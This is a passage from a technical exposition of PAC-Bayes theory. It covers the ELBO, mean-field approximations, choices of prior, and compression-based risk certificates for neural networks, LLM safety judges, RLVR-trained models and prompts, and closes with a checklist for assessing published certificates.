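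The gap between log p(S) and the ELBO is KL(ρ‖posterior). This follows from the variational identity in the previous section with log loss and λ = n, where Z is the marginal likelihood p(S) and the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian one. Since p(S) does not depend on ρ, raising the ELBO by one nat lowers this KL by one nat, even if we can compute neither p(S) nor the posterior. Chérief-Abdellatif (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Meets Variational Inference*, gives this as the reason for measuring closeness by KL(ρ‖posterior). The reverse divergence, KL(posterior‖ρ), is an average over the posterior, which we cannot sample from.

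In the earlier example of a fair coin and a biased one, three heads in a row had a marginal likelihood of 0.427, whose logarithm is −0.851. The ELBO is −1.198 if ρ equals the prior and −1.009 if ρ puts all its weight on the biased coin. It reaches −0.851 only at the posterior, which gives the biased coin a weight of 0.85.

### The match with the linear bound

For independent examples and log loss, ln p(S|θ) = −n r(θ). Dividing the negative ELBO by n therefore gives

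−ELBO/n = E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/n.

The linear bound at λ = n is

E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/n + ln(1/δ)/n + C²/8.

The first two terms are the same in both, and the last two do not depend on ρ. The distribution that maximises the ELBO therefore minimises the bound, whether ρ ranges over all distributions or only over a chosen family.

The match requires a finite C, but log loss has no upper limit. A common remedy is to clip the loss by replacing any predicted probability below a small value p_min with p_min. Clipping changes the objective only for examples whose predicted probability is below p_min.

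### Two inequalities about one expression

The quantity E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/n is at least −ln p(S)/n. This inequality concerns only the training data and holds for any dataset. Adding the two extra terms gives an upper bound on the true risk E_ρ R, but this bound holds only with probability 1 − δ and requires independent examples and a bounded loss.

In the coin example, −ELBO/n at the posterior is 0.284 nats per throw, which equals −ln p(S)/n. The coin could still be fair, since a fair coin gives three heads one time in eight. In that case the posterior's true risk is 1.13 nats per throw, about four times as much, because the posterior puts most of its weight on the biased coin. With δ = 0.05 and C = ln 10, the largest loss that either model can incur here, the PAC-Bayes bound is 0.284 + 0.999 + 0.663 = 1.94, which is loose but valid. Without the last two terms, the ELBO does not give a guaranteed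 bound on the true risk, however close it is to the log evidence.

As n grows, ln(1/δ)/n vanishes but C²/8 stays constant. If p_min is 0.0001, then C = 9.21 and C²/8 = 10.6 nats, which is more than the largest possible loss. The linear bound at λ = n is then vacuous for every ρ. Chérief-Abdellatif notes more generally that this bound becomes informative with more data only if λ/n shrinks towards zero. A learner can still use the ELBO to find ρ and then insert it into a tighter bound.

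### What a restricted family costs

When ρ is restricted to the chosen family, the variational identity implies that the linear bound at any member q is higher than at the Gibbs posterior G_λ by KL(q‖G_λ)/λ.

The usual family for neural networks is the normal distributions with independent weights, which is called a mean-field approximation. A network with 118,282 weights needs a mean and a variance for each weight. Allowing correlations between weights would add about seven billion covariances.

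Suppose that the Gibbs posterior for a pair of weights is normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent fit has the right means, but its variances are 0.19. This is how much one weight varies when the other is held fixed. The remaining divergence is

½ ln(1/(1 − 0.81)) ≈ 0.83 nats.

Keeping the correct variances of 1 would give a divergence of 3.43 nats, because q would put too much weight on combinations that are very unlikely under the Gibbs posterior. Mean-field fits therefore tend to be too narrow. With 5,000 such pairs, the divergences of the narrower fits add up to about 4,150 nats, which adds 0.07 to the bound at λ = n = 60,000.

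Ujváry and colleagues found gaps of similar size on MNIST. With the full training sets, the estimated certificates for the Gibbs posterior were 3 to 6 percentage points lower than those for mean-field fits. But these gaps concern the error rate, whereas the formula for the mean-field penalty applies to the loss used for fitting, which was a clipped log loss divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. We can estimate the penalty from their figures by adding the training loss to the KL divergence per example and comparing the sums for the two posteriors. On the odd-or-even task with all 60,000 examples, the sum is 0.0375 for the mean-field fit and 0.0317 for the Gibbs posterior, a difference of 0.006, or about 350 nats in total. The gap in the certificates is much larger, at 5.6 percentage points, because the Gibbs samples have lower training error.

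The Gibbs posterior minimises the same sum, so no mean-field fit can have a lower one. But the estimated sum was lower for the mean-field fit in four of the six settings (three tasks, each with all or half of the data), which indicates a problem with some of the estimates. Ujváry and colleagues suspect that they considerably overestimated the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior. If so, the true penalty for using a mean-field approximation is larger than these figures suggest, including the 0.006 above.

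Doubling the training set from 30,000 to 60,000 examples did not reduce the effect of the restriction. The gap between the certificates rose from 0.5 to 3.1 points on the full ten-class task and from 2.6 to 5.6 on the odd-or-even task, and it stayed above 5 on the third task, which used shrunken images. If the Gibbs posterior kept its shape and only became narrower, KL(q‖G_λ) would stay constant and the effect of the restriction would shrink in proportion to 1/n, but these networks had not reached that regime.

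### Training a network with the objective

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the name "PAC-Bayes with Backprop" to methods that minimise a PAC-Bayes bound by stochastic gradient descent. They took inspiration from Bayes by Backprop, a Bayesian method by Blundell and colleagues, and the two approaches share most of their procedure.

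Each weight has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and training adjusts both. This is difficult because the expected loss is an average over q, which changes with m and s. The reparameterisation trick writes a random weight as θ = m + sξ, where ξ is a standard normal variable whose distribution doesn't depend on m or s, so we can draw ξ and differentiate as usual. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to θ, the derivatives with respect to m and s are g and gξ. For example, if the loss is θ², m = 1 and s = 0.5, then g = 2(1 + 0.5ξ). The averages of g and gξ over ξ are 2 and 1, which are the correct derivatives of the expected loss m² + s².

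The KL term needs no sampling. If the prior for a weight has mean m₀ and standard deviation σ, the weight contributes

ln(σ/s) + [s² + (m − m₀)²]/(2σ²) − ½.

A weight whose posterior has half the prior standard deviation σ and a mean shifted by σ/2 adds 0.44 nats to the KL divergence. If all 118,282 weights changed this much, the KL term at λ = n = 60,000 would be 0.87, close to the maximum of 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. In the mean-field fit that Ujváry and colleagues trained on full MNIST, each weight contributed only about 0.01 nats on average, so most weights must have stayed very close to the prior.

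In minibatch training, the average loss on a random batch is an unbiased estimate of r(θ), so the KL term is still KL(q‖π)/n, where n is the size of the whole training set. An easy mistake is to divide by the batch size instead. With batches of 250 from 60,000 training examples, this makes the KL term 240 times too large and holds q close to the prior.

Gradient descent, like the samplers in the previous section, needs a smooth surrogate for the error rate, and log loss serves as one. The binary-KL bound and its relaxations need a loss between 0 and 1, so Ujváry and colleagues rescale the clipped log loss. A classifier that picks the most probable class errs only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on each error is at least ln 2. The error rate is therefore at most the expected log loss divided by ln 2, but this bound is loose. On full MNIST, the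 mean-field certificate for the rescaled loss was 0.101, or 0.93 nats before rescaling, which gives an upper bound of 134% on the error rate.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore compute a separate certificate for the 0–1 loss after training. This takes two steps, because the average training error under q also has no explicit formula:

1. Draw m weight vectors from q and average their error rates on the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the exact average E_q r is at most the largest p for which the binary KL between the sampled average and p is no more than ln(2/δ′)/m.
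2. Insert this limit and KL(q‖π) into the binary-KL bound with confidence parameter δ. The certificate then holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

Taking more draws noticeably lowers the limit in the first step. With a sampled error of 10% and δ′ = 0.025, the limit is 13.0% for 1,000 draws, 10.9% for 10,000 and 10.3% for 100,000. For the mean-field fit on full MNIST, the certificate would be 0.199 if the sampled training error of 12.4% were exact. The sampling correction raises it to 0.207.

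The result certifies only the stochastic predictor. It gives no guarantee for the network with mean weights, even though that network may well be more accurate.

### What a KL weight other than 1 means

Many implementations multiply the KL term by an adjustable factor κ. The objective E_q r + κ KL(q‖π)/n is the linear bound's objective with data weight λ = n/κ, so κ is the temperature T. With κ = 0.1, for example, the target is a Gibbs posterior at λ = 10n, which fits the training data more closely than the Bayesian posterior does.

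Blundell and colleagues used such a factor, κ, to reduce the weight of the KL term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this a "KL attenuating trick" and consider it an advantage that their own methods do not alter the objective. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) analyses the trick theoretically and uses the analysis to motivate a new way of optimising bounds for non-differentiable losses. A learner may use any κ during training, but the certificate must contain the whole KL divergence. Reporting the objective with κ = 0.1 as a bound would leave out nine tenths of that term.

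Rescaling the loss can also change the weight on the KL term without anyone noticing. Dividing log loss by 9.21 to bring it between 0 and 1 has the same effect on the minimiser as multiplying the KL term by 9.21. Ujváry and colleagues set λ = n for the rescaled loss, so their Gibbs posterior has a temperature of 9.2 relative to ordinary log loss, well above the Bayesian value of 1. Thiemann's bound allows λ up to 2n for a loss between 0 and 1, so training with it on this rescaled loss always corresponds to a temperature above 4.6.

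### When the approximation learns as fast as the exact posterior

The price formula gives the cost of a family for one dataset, but the Gibbs posterior in it depends on the data. To study how the cost changes as n grows, Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, compare guarantees that involve only the true risk. For bounded losses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the variational approximation is at most the smallest value of

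E_ρ R + (2/λ)[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ) + a Hoeffding term]

over all ρ in the family. The exact Gibbs posterior has the same guarantee with ρ ranging over all distributions. The family therefore needs to contain only one distribution that has nearly the lowest possible risk and is not too far from the prior.

A narrow normal distribution centred on the best parameter often qualifies. If the loss changes smoothly with θ and the standard deviation is 1/λ, the risk rises by an amount proportional to 1/λ, while the KL divergence for d parameters grows only like d ln λ. Chérief-Abdellatif shows that the excess risk then shrinks at the rate λ/n + 1/λ, up to logarithmic factors. The best choice of λ is proportional to √n, which gives a rate of 1/√n.

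Alquier and colleagues make this precise for linear classifiers with d features and n training examples. If classifiers with similar weights disagree on few inputs and λ = √(nd), the true risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most √(d/n) ln(4ne²) plus smaller terms. This bound is the same for the exact posterior and for normal distributions with correlated or independent weights. With ten features and 100,000 examples, its main term is about 0.15. If few inputs lie near the best decision boundary, a larger λ improves the rate to d ln(n)/n.

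Experiments by Alquier and colleagues show that methods with equal guarantees can perform differently. On the Breast dataset, the mean-field approximation misclassified 35.1% of cases, while a normal approximation with correlations and a sampler for the exact posterior both misclassified 1.1%. On the Indian dataset, the rates were 48.0%, 25.5% and 26.2% respectively. On the DNA dataset, all three methods misclassified 23.6%. Alquier and colleagues suggest that the mean-field family may be too small for some datasets, or that the optimiser may stop at a poor local optimum. The theorem does not rule out either problem at a given sample size, because its constants and logarithms allow large differences in performance.

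These results need bounded losses, and their choices of λ do not cover Bayes' rule. Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, treat unbounded log loss by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/α. Suppose first that some model θ₀ generated the data. They require the family to contain a distribution ρₙ for which

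- the average KL divergence from the true data distribution to the models drawn from ρₙ is at most εₙ, and so is the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio, and
- KL(ρₙ‖π) is at most nεₙ.

With probability at least 1 − 2/(nεₙ), the Rényi divergence of order α between the model's data distribution and the true one, averaged over the variational approximation, is then at most 2(1 + α)εₙ/(1 − α). For a smooth model with d parameters, the narrow normal distribution described above gives an εₙ of order d ln(n)/n. The factor multiplying εₙ is 6 for α = 0.5 and 38 for α = 0.9. It grows to infinity as the temperature α approaches its Bayesian value of 1, so the bound becomes uninformative there.

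If no model in the family generated the data, a similar result bounds the expected distance. At α = 0.5 the bound is 3εₙ plus the KL divergence from the truth to the closest model. The two sides of the inequality measure distance differently, so the bound is informative only when the closest model is quite good.

### The ordinary posterior, and results from 2026

*Convergence Rates of Variational Posterior Distributions* (Zhang and Gao, 2019) covers the case α = 1. It proves that the variational approximation converges at a rate no worse than the sum of the exact posterior's convergence rate and 1/n times the expected KL divergence from the best member of the family to the posterior. The second term is the price formula averaged over datasets. The extension to α = 1 requires the additional assumption that statistical tests can distinguish the true distribution from models far away from it.

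For mean-field families, Zhang and Gao give a condition that involves only the prior and the model. If the prior treats the parameters as independent, a box-shaped region of good parameters with sufficient prior weight is enough. The box shape matters because the prior restricted to a box still has independent parameters and so belongs to the family. A long diagonal ridge of good parameters, like the one for the correlated pair above, contains only small boxes.

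Zhang and Gao's rate is an upper bound, and they construct examples in which the variational approximation converges faster than the exact posterior. This can happen when the variational family excludes irregular solutions that the posterior weights too heavily.

Nguyen, Westerhout and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of variational approximations under bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence*, prove consistency, which is a weaker result than a convergence rate. If the exact posterior concentrates on a single parameter as n grows, and the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior stays bounded, then the approximation concentrates on the same parameter. The optimiser need not find the best member of the variational family, as long as the gap between its ELBO and the best member's also stays bounded.

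The key step is the change-of-measure inequality with h equal to t on a region A and zero elsewhere. It limits the weight that the approximation q can give to A:

q(A) ≤ [KL(q‖posterior) + e^t × posterior(A)] / t, for any t > 0.

If the divergence is 5 nats and the posterior gives A a weight of exp(−100), then setting t = 100 gives an upper bound of 6% on q(A). For the 5,000 correlated pairs, the divergence is 4,150 nats, so t would have to exceed 4,150 for the bound to fall below 1, which would require the posterior weight of A to be extremely small. The theorem guarantees the right limit for a model of fixed size but does not establish how much data is needed to get close to it.

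Nguyen and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be weakened much. If the posterior is normal around 0 and the approximation has the same shrinking variance but a fixed wrong mean, the divergence can grow arbitrarily slowly while the approximation concentrates on the wrong value. A bounded divergence is not necessary, however. A posterior with standard deviation 1/n and an approximation with standard deviation 1/√n both concentrate on 0, although the divergence between them grows without limit. Nguyen and colleagues verify the condition for normal approximations in a class of generalised linear models, under assumptions on the prior and the inputs.

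An approximation that follows the posterior closely also shares its faults. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, recall an example in which each of n observations has a probability of 2/n of falling between 0.1 and 0.9, and is otherwise uniform between 0 and 0.1. The models are uniform distributions from 0 to θ. The model with θ = 0.1 describes the data very well, but a single observation above 0.1 gives it a likelihood of zero, so the Bayesian posterior excludes it. This happens in about 86% of datasets.

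Khribch and Alquier replace the log-likelihood with a comparison between pairs of models in which each observation contributes at most 1/n in either direction. They prove PAC-Bayes guarantees for the resulting Gibbs posterior and its variational approximations, including for data with a fraction of corrupted observations. In their experiments, the method took about as much computation as standard variational inference. The constants in the theory are large. For the exact Gibbs posterior at λ = n/8, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance contains KL terms multiplied by 96/n and 192/n. The squared distance is never more than 1, so with 1,000 observations, a divergence of 6 nats in the second term is enough to make the bound vacuous.

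## Choosing the prior and certifying a trained network

A learner can optimise ρ after seeing the data, and can also tune λ in exchange for a slightly looser bound, but has to fix the prior π beforehand. The choice of prior usually determines whether a certificate is useful. On MNIST, for example, a better prior lowered the certified error of one type of network from 0.316 to 0.028.

### The best bound depends on how the prior distributes training error

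Picard-Weibel and colleagues study bounds that depend on ρ only through its average training loss and its divergence from π, and that increase with both. The linear, square-root and binary-KL bounds all have this form. The minimum of such a bound over all ρ depends only on the distribution of the training loss r(θ) when θ is drawn from π. The number of parameters and the architecture affect this minimum only if they change that distribution.

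For the linear bound, this follows from the minimum −(1/λ) ln Z, because Z = E_π exp(−λr) depends only on the training losses and their prior weights. For the other bounds, the proof compares predictors with equal training loss. Suppose two such predictors each have prior weight 0.25, and ρ gives them weights 0.8 and 0.1. Giving each 0.45 instead leaves the average training loss unchanged and lowers the KL divergence by 0.31 nats. An optimal ρ therefore weights predictors with equal training loss in proportion to their prior weights.

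Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that shifting prior weight towards lower training losses never worsens the best bound. Their results do not cover Bernstein-type or coin-betting bounds, which depend on more than the average loss.

The theorem helps explain why the KL term did not grow when experimenters certified larger networks, a result that had puzzled them. They had trained their priors on part of the data. Under such a prior, the larger networks already had lower error, so moving weight to better predictors gained less and the optimal ρ stayed closer to π.

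It also limits what a certificate can explain. Suppose that, on a two-class dataset, a prior gave the same distribution of training errors for the real labels as for random ones. The best bound would then be the same for both, and a valid bound for random labels must be at least 1/2. A useful certificate for the real labels is therefore possible only if π favours predictors that fit them. The certificate confirms that the prior suited the data, but doesn't show why.

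### How much prior weight a certificate needs

The formula for the minimum shows how much weight is enough. For a loss between 0 and 1, the linear bound at the Gibbs posterior is at most a target G only if

ln Z ≥ −λG + ln(1/δ) + λ²/(8n).

Let w be the prior weight of predictors with training error below r₀. Each of these contributes at most 1 to the average Z, and every other predictor contributes at most exp(−λr₀), so Z ≤ w + exp(−λr₀). Combining the two inequalities gives

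w ≥ (1/δ) exp(−λG + λ²/(8n)) − exp(−λr₀).

The first term is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ. Picard-Weibel and colleagues use n = 60,000, δ = 0.035 and G = 0.015, realistic values for MNIST. The first term is then about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and the second is negligible for r₀ = 0.01. Their numerical analysis shows that no other λ reduces the requirement. The prior must therefore put a total weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹¹ on predictors with less than 1% training error.

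This condition is hard to meet with a prior chosen without using the labels. Guessing each image's class independently at random would give an error below 1.65% with probability less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even if every classifier drawn from the prior sorted the images into 20 clusters, each containing a single digit, and assigned a random class to each cluster, the probability of labelling every image correctly would be 10⁻²⁰.

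However, the threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ applies only to the linear bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect tighter bounds to require less prior weight, and the binary-KL bound requires far less. For the prior with 20 clusters, choosing the perfect labelling gives a KL divergence of ln(10²⁰) ≈ 46 nats and a binary-KL bound of 0.0009. If the posterior makes no training errors, a certificate of 0.015 allows a KL divergence of 897 nats, which corresponds to a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁹⁰. The theorem about training losses still holds for the binary-KL bound, but the numerical obstacle is much smaller than under the linear bound.

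### A prior centred at the initial weights

Training usually starts from random weights drawn without looking at the data, so a learner may centre a normal prior on them. The KL divergence then depends on how far training moves the weights. If each of a network's 470,000 weights moves by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the shift in the means adds 2,350 nats to the divergence. If the prior were centred at zero instead, and the weights ended up about one standard deviation away from it, the shift would add about 235,000 nats.

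Centring the prior at the initial weights also keeps an arbitrary choice between equivalent networks from increasing the KL term. Reordering the hidden units of a network does not change its predictions, so every good network has many equivalent copies. Training tends to end near a copy close to the initial weights, and therefore close to the prior's centre.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used such a prior in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to obtain the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes certificates for deep networks. They chose the prior's variance from a grid and accounted for the choice with a union bound. They trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the stochastic predictor had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and a KL divergence of 5,144 nats. The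 certificate was 16.1%, nearly five times the test error but far better than earlier bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

Random weights can make a worse prior as a network gets deeper. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the output becomes insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows. A prior over such networks puts almost no probability on good classifiers.

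### A prior trained on part of the data

A more effective method is to divide the training set into parts A and B. The learner trains a network on A, centres the prior on the network's weights, and computes the bound on B alone, so n is the size of B. The posterior may use both parts, since the theorem holds for every ρ as long as the prior is independent of B.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues learned the prior from half of MNIST and obtained much lower certificates than with a data-independent prior. At 96.5% confidence, the certificate was 2.79% for a fully connected network with a test error of 2.0%, and 1.55% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.0%.

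Using more data for the prior improves the prior but leaves fewer examples for the bound. On CIFAR-10, the improvement outweighed the loss of examples when the share of data used for the prior rose from 50% to 70%. The certificate fell from 0.290 to 0.238 for a nine-layer network and from 0.195 to 0.167 for a fifteen-layer one.

### A prior that favours short descriptions

A prior based on file size leaves all the data available for the bound. The learner fixes a code before seeing the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. If L is the length of a predictor's codeword in bits, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights 2^(−L) sum to at most 1, so they can be normalised into a prior. For a posterior that puts all its mass on one predictor, the KL term is then at most L ln 2 nats.

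Lamb and colleagues state their result with the Solomonoff prior, which uses the length of the shortest program that produces the predictor. This length is uncomputable in general, but any actual codeword gives an upper bound on it, which is enough for a valid certificate. The posterior can put all its weight on one compressed predictor because the set of possible files is countable. The certificate then covers the deployed predictor without requiring random draws at prediction time.

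For a large language model, the code only needs to describe the change made by fine-tuning, provided that the original model does not depend on the data in the bound. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a product of two thin trainable matrices. On the BeaverTails benchmark, with about 300,000 examples, the compressed descriptions of these adaptors still took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, so every certificate was vacuous.

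A more compact method, TinyLoRA, trains only a few numbers per layer and uses them to combine fixed random matrices. In the smallest version for Llama Guard 3 8B, each of the 32 layers has one trainable number. At 2 bits each, these numbers take 64 bits. Giving each layer its own 16-bit scale to convert the stored value back to a weight adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. Lamb and colleagues use a single scale for all layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

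To make the file self-delimiting, they add a short prefix that encodes its length. The total is

L + ⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. For 576 bits this gives 592 bits, or 410 nats, and for 80 bits it gives 91 bits, or 63 nats.

For the smallest benchmark, Egida, with n = 792 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term is 6.7 nats. The right-hand side of the binary-KL bound falls from 417/792 = 0.527 to 70/792 = 0.088. If the training error is 15% in both cases, the certificate falls from 0.65 to 0.34. With the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails and the same training error, the same cut would lower the certificate only from 0.170 to 0.158.

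The amount of data also determines how coarsely to store the weights. Suppose that shortening a file to 80 bits raises the training error from 15% to 16%. On Egida, the shorter file lowers the certificate if it saves more than about 12 bits, but on BeaverTails it has to save more than about 420. This fits the results of Lamb and colleagues, whose average certificates were lowest with 2-bit storage on the two smaller benchmarks and with 4-bit storage on the two larger ones.

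### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues certified five safety judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the range of certified error rates across the judges, at 95% confidence, with the test errors of ordinary LoRA for comparison.

| Benchmark | n | Certificate | Test error | Test error with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
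| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within two percentage points of the test errors. On Egida, they are 19 to 24 points higher but still below the 50% error of random guessing. The size of the judge had less effect on the certificate than the length of the adaptor's description.

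Lamb and colleagues say that compression generally reduces accuracy slightly. On Egida, however, the compressed judges had error rates 3 to 9 percentage points higher than judges trained with ordinary LoRA, and two of them made about twice as many errors. These differences are imprecise because the Egida test set has only 196 examples, but all five compressed judges did worse.

The same method certifies the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. This score matters for a judge that blocks a response only when its probability of being unsafe exceeds a threshold. The certificates ranged from 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and from 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida.

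### Certificates for models that generate answers

A model that writes solutions to problems usually samples its output at random, unlike a judge, which gives a fixed answer to each input. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends compression bounds to models that sample their output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on generated code, and rewards the model for correct ones.

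A model generates a token by scoring every possible token and sampling one according to the scores. Zhu and colleagues use an equivalent procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise has the same distribution for every model, and the output is a deterministic function of the problem, the noise and the model's weights, so the usual argument applies.

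For m training problems, k sampled answers to each and a description of C bits, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) √( [C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2m) ).

The 1/√k term accounts for the randomness of the answers. Testing every training problem many times takes a lot of compute, so accuracy is measured on a random sample of 4,096 problems, with 64 answers to each. With δ = 0.05, sampling lowers the certified accuracy by a further 2.2 percentage points.

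Their training method separates learning from compression. They first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They then train a student with a TinyLoRA adaptor to imitate the teacher, and round each number in the student's adaptor to one of five values. The bound's complexity term depends only on the final student. The students retained 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their descriptions were on average 14,796 times shorter than the teachers'.

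In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the student's. A description of about 7,000 bits would account for the size of the gaps between the certified accuracy and the student's. The formula and the sampling correction together subtract about 10 points with 456,285 mathematics problems and about 6 points with 2,544,390 database queries.

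### Certificates for prompts

A user can search for a better prompt instead of changing a model's weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) uses a language model as the prior over prompts. A prompt with probability P under this prior has a complexity penalty of ln(1/P) nats, so natural wording has a smaller penalty than unusual wording.

Mentioning the task in the prior model's context further raises the prior probability of relevant prompts. The negative log probability of "Does this input contain hate speech?" is 39.6 nats when the prior model starts from an empty text and 26.9 nats after an introduction that mentions hate speech detection. Madras and colleagues searched for prompts that minimised the bound on a two-class hate speech dataset, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best was "Is this hate speech?", with a negative log probability of 17.4 nats after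 that introduction. It had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a reported bound of 0.468 at 90% confidence, with n = 160.

That value does not follow from the paper's formula, which gives 0.61 for these inputs and reaches 0.468 only with about 250 examples. The binary-KL bound gives 0.37 with 160 examples, so the prompt still has a non-vacuous certificate if the examples were a random sample of fixed size. But the search procedure tested promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size depended on the results, and a valid certificate would have to account for this.

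### Test-set bounds in disguise

If a certificate uses part of the data to train the prior, the examples kept for the bound could also serve as a test set for the network at the centre of the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared fourteen published certificates with the corresponding test-set bounds, and the test-set bound was tighter in thirteen cases.

| Dataset or network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound |
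|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, fifteen layers, 70% for prior | 0.1667 | 0.1560 |
| Spambase | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| Electricity | 0.223 | 0.229 |

The test-set bounds appear to be reconstructions. They match what Chernoff's inequality gives for the published test errors and a test set as large as the part of the data kept for the bound. Actually running this test would give slightly different numbers, but for most of the fourteen cases the gap is too large for this to matter.

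Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that little learning happens after the prior is trained. A low certificate requires a narrow prior, since a wide one includes many poor networks, and a narrow prior keeps the posterior close to the prior's centre. The PAC-Bayes calculation is then a complicated way to test a network that was already good.

One reply is that a PAC-Bayes posterior can learn from all the data. In Foong and colleagues' small tasks, doing so roughly halved the true risk. This advantage largely disappears if the posterior barely differs from the prior.

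The objection does not apply to a compression prior that is independent of the data, because every example can be used both to train the network and to compute the bound. A test set may still give a better guarantee. For Zhu and colleagues' models, holding out 4,096 problems would take less than 1% of the data in each domain. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 1.9 points from the measured accuracy, and the guarantee would also apply to the teacher, which is more accurate.

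Lamb and colleagues also value the PAC-Bayes bound for its complexity term. They compared two ways of choosing among adaptors for one judge, by the lowest certificate or by the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test error was 21.7% when choosing by certificate and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error. On Egida, choosing by certificate gave a simpler adaptor with a test error of 20.4%, compared with 16.8% when choosing by held-out error. In this comparison, accounting for complexity tightened the guarantee but did not lead to better predictors.

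Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use unlabelled held-out examples to certify a network that has no useful bound of its own. They train a simpler surrogate that does have a certificate, then measure how often the two models disagree on those examples. The network can be wrong only if the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of the two rates. Suppose the surrogate has a certified error of 5%, and the models disagree on 2% of 10,000 unlabelled examples. With δ = 0.05, Chernoff's inequality bounds the true disagreement rate at 2.4%, so the network's error is at most 7.4%. If the surrogate's certificate also uses δ = 0.05, the combined guarantee has 90% confidence.

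### A learnable problem without a useful bound

For some simple problems, no fixed prior gives a useful PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 1 to k, with those above an unknown threshold t labelled positive and the rest negative. A learner can place the threshold just below the smallest example labelled positive. With 1,000 examples, this rule has an error of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, however large k is.

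Any prior over the k possible thresholds gives at least one of them, t, a weight of 1/k or less. Suppose t is the correct threshold and the inputs are t and t + 1 with equal probability. Every other threshold misclassifies one of these two inputs, so its error rate is 1/2. If ρ puts all its weight on t, its KL divergence from the prior is at least ln k nats. For k = 2²⁰⁰⁰, this is 1,386 nats, and the binary-KL bound with 1,000 examples is at least 0.75. Spreading ρ over other thresholds does not bring the bound below 1/2.

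*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves more generally that, for any algorithm that learns such thresholds, there is a data distribution without label noise for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. A loose PAC-Bayes bound is therefore not evidence that an algorithm fails to generalise.

Splitting the data avoids the problem. A learner can use 500 examples to find the threshold, put all the prior weight on it and leave ρ equal to π. The bound then reduces to a test-set bound on the other 500 examples. If the threshold makes no errors on them, its true error is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence.

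### Checking a published certificate

A reader can judge most certificates with five questions:

1. Is the prior independent of the data in the bound? Madras and colleagues also tried a prior that they had optimised using prompts from an earlier search, but they do not say which examples that search used. If they were the same ones, the resulting bound is invalid. For a fine-tuned language model, the same problem arises if the certification examples were in its original training data. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no such overlap for their judges.

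2. Does it cover the predictor that people will use? The certificates of Dziugaite and Roy and of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues apply to networks that draw new weights for each prediction. A compression certificate applies to the compressed model but not to the original.

3. Does it include the error from random sampling? If someone estimates the training error of a stochastic predictor from a finite number of draws, the certificate needs a correction. The same applies to accuracy measured on a sample of the training problems, and the formula of Zhu and colleagues requires that sample to be independent of the chosen model.

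4. Does it pay for every choice made using the data? These include λ, the prior's variance, the sample size and the selected model. The cost can be small. Recording one of K configurations takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so choosing among a thousand adds only 10 bits. A prompt that someone picks after seeing the data also has to be part of the description.

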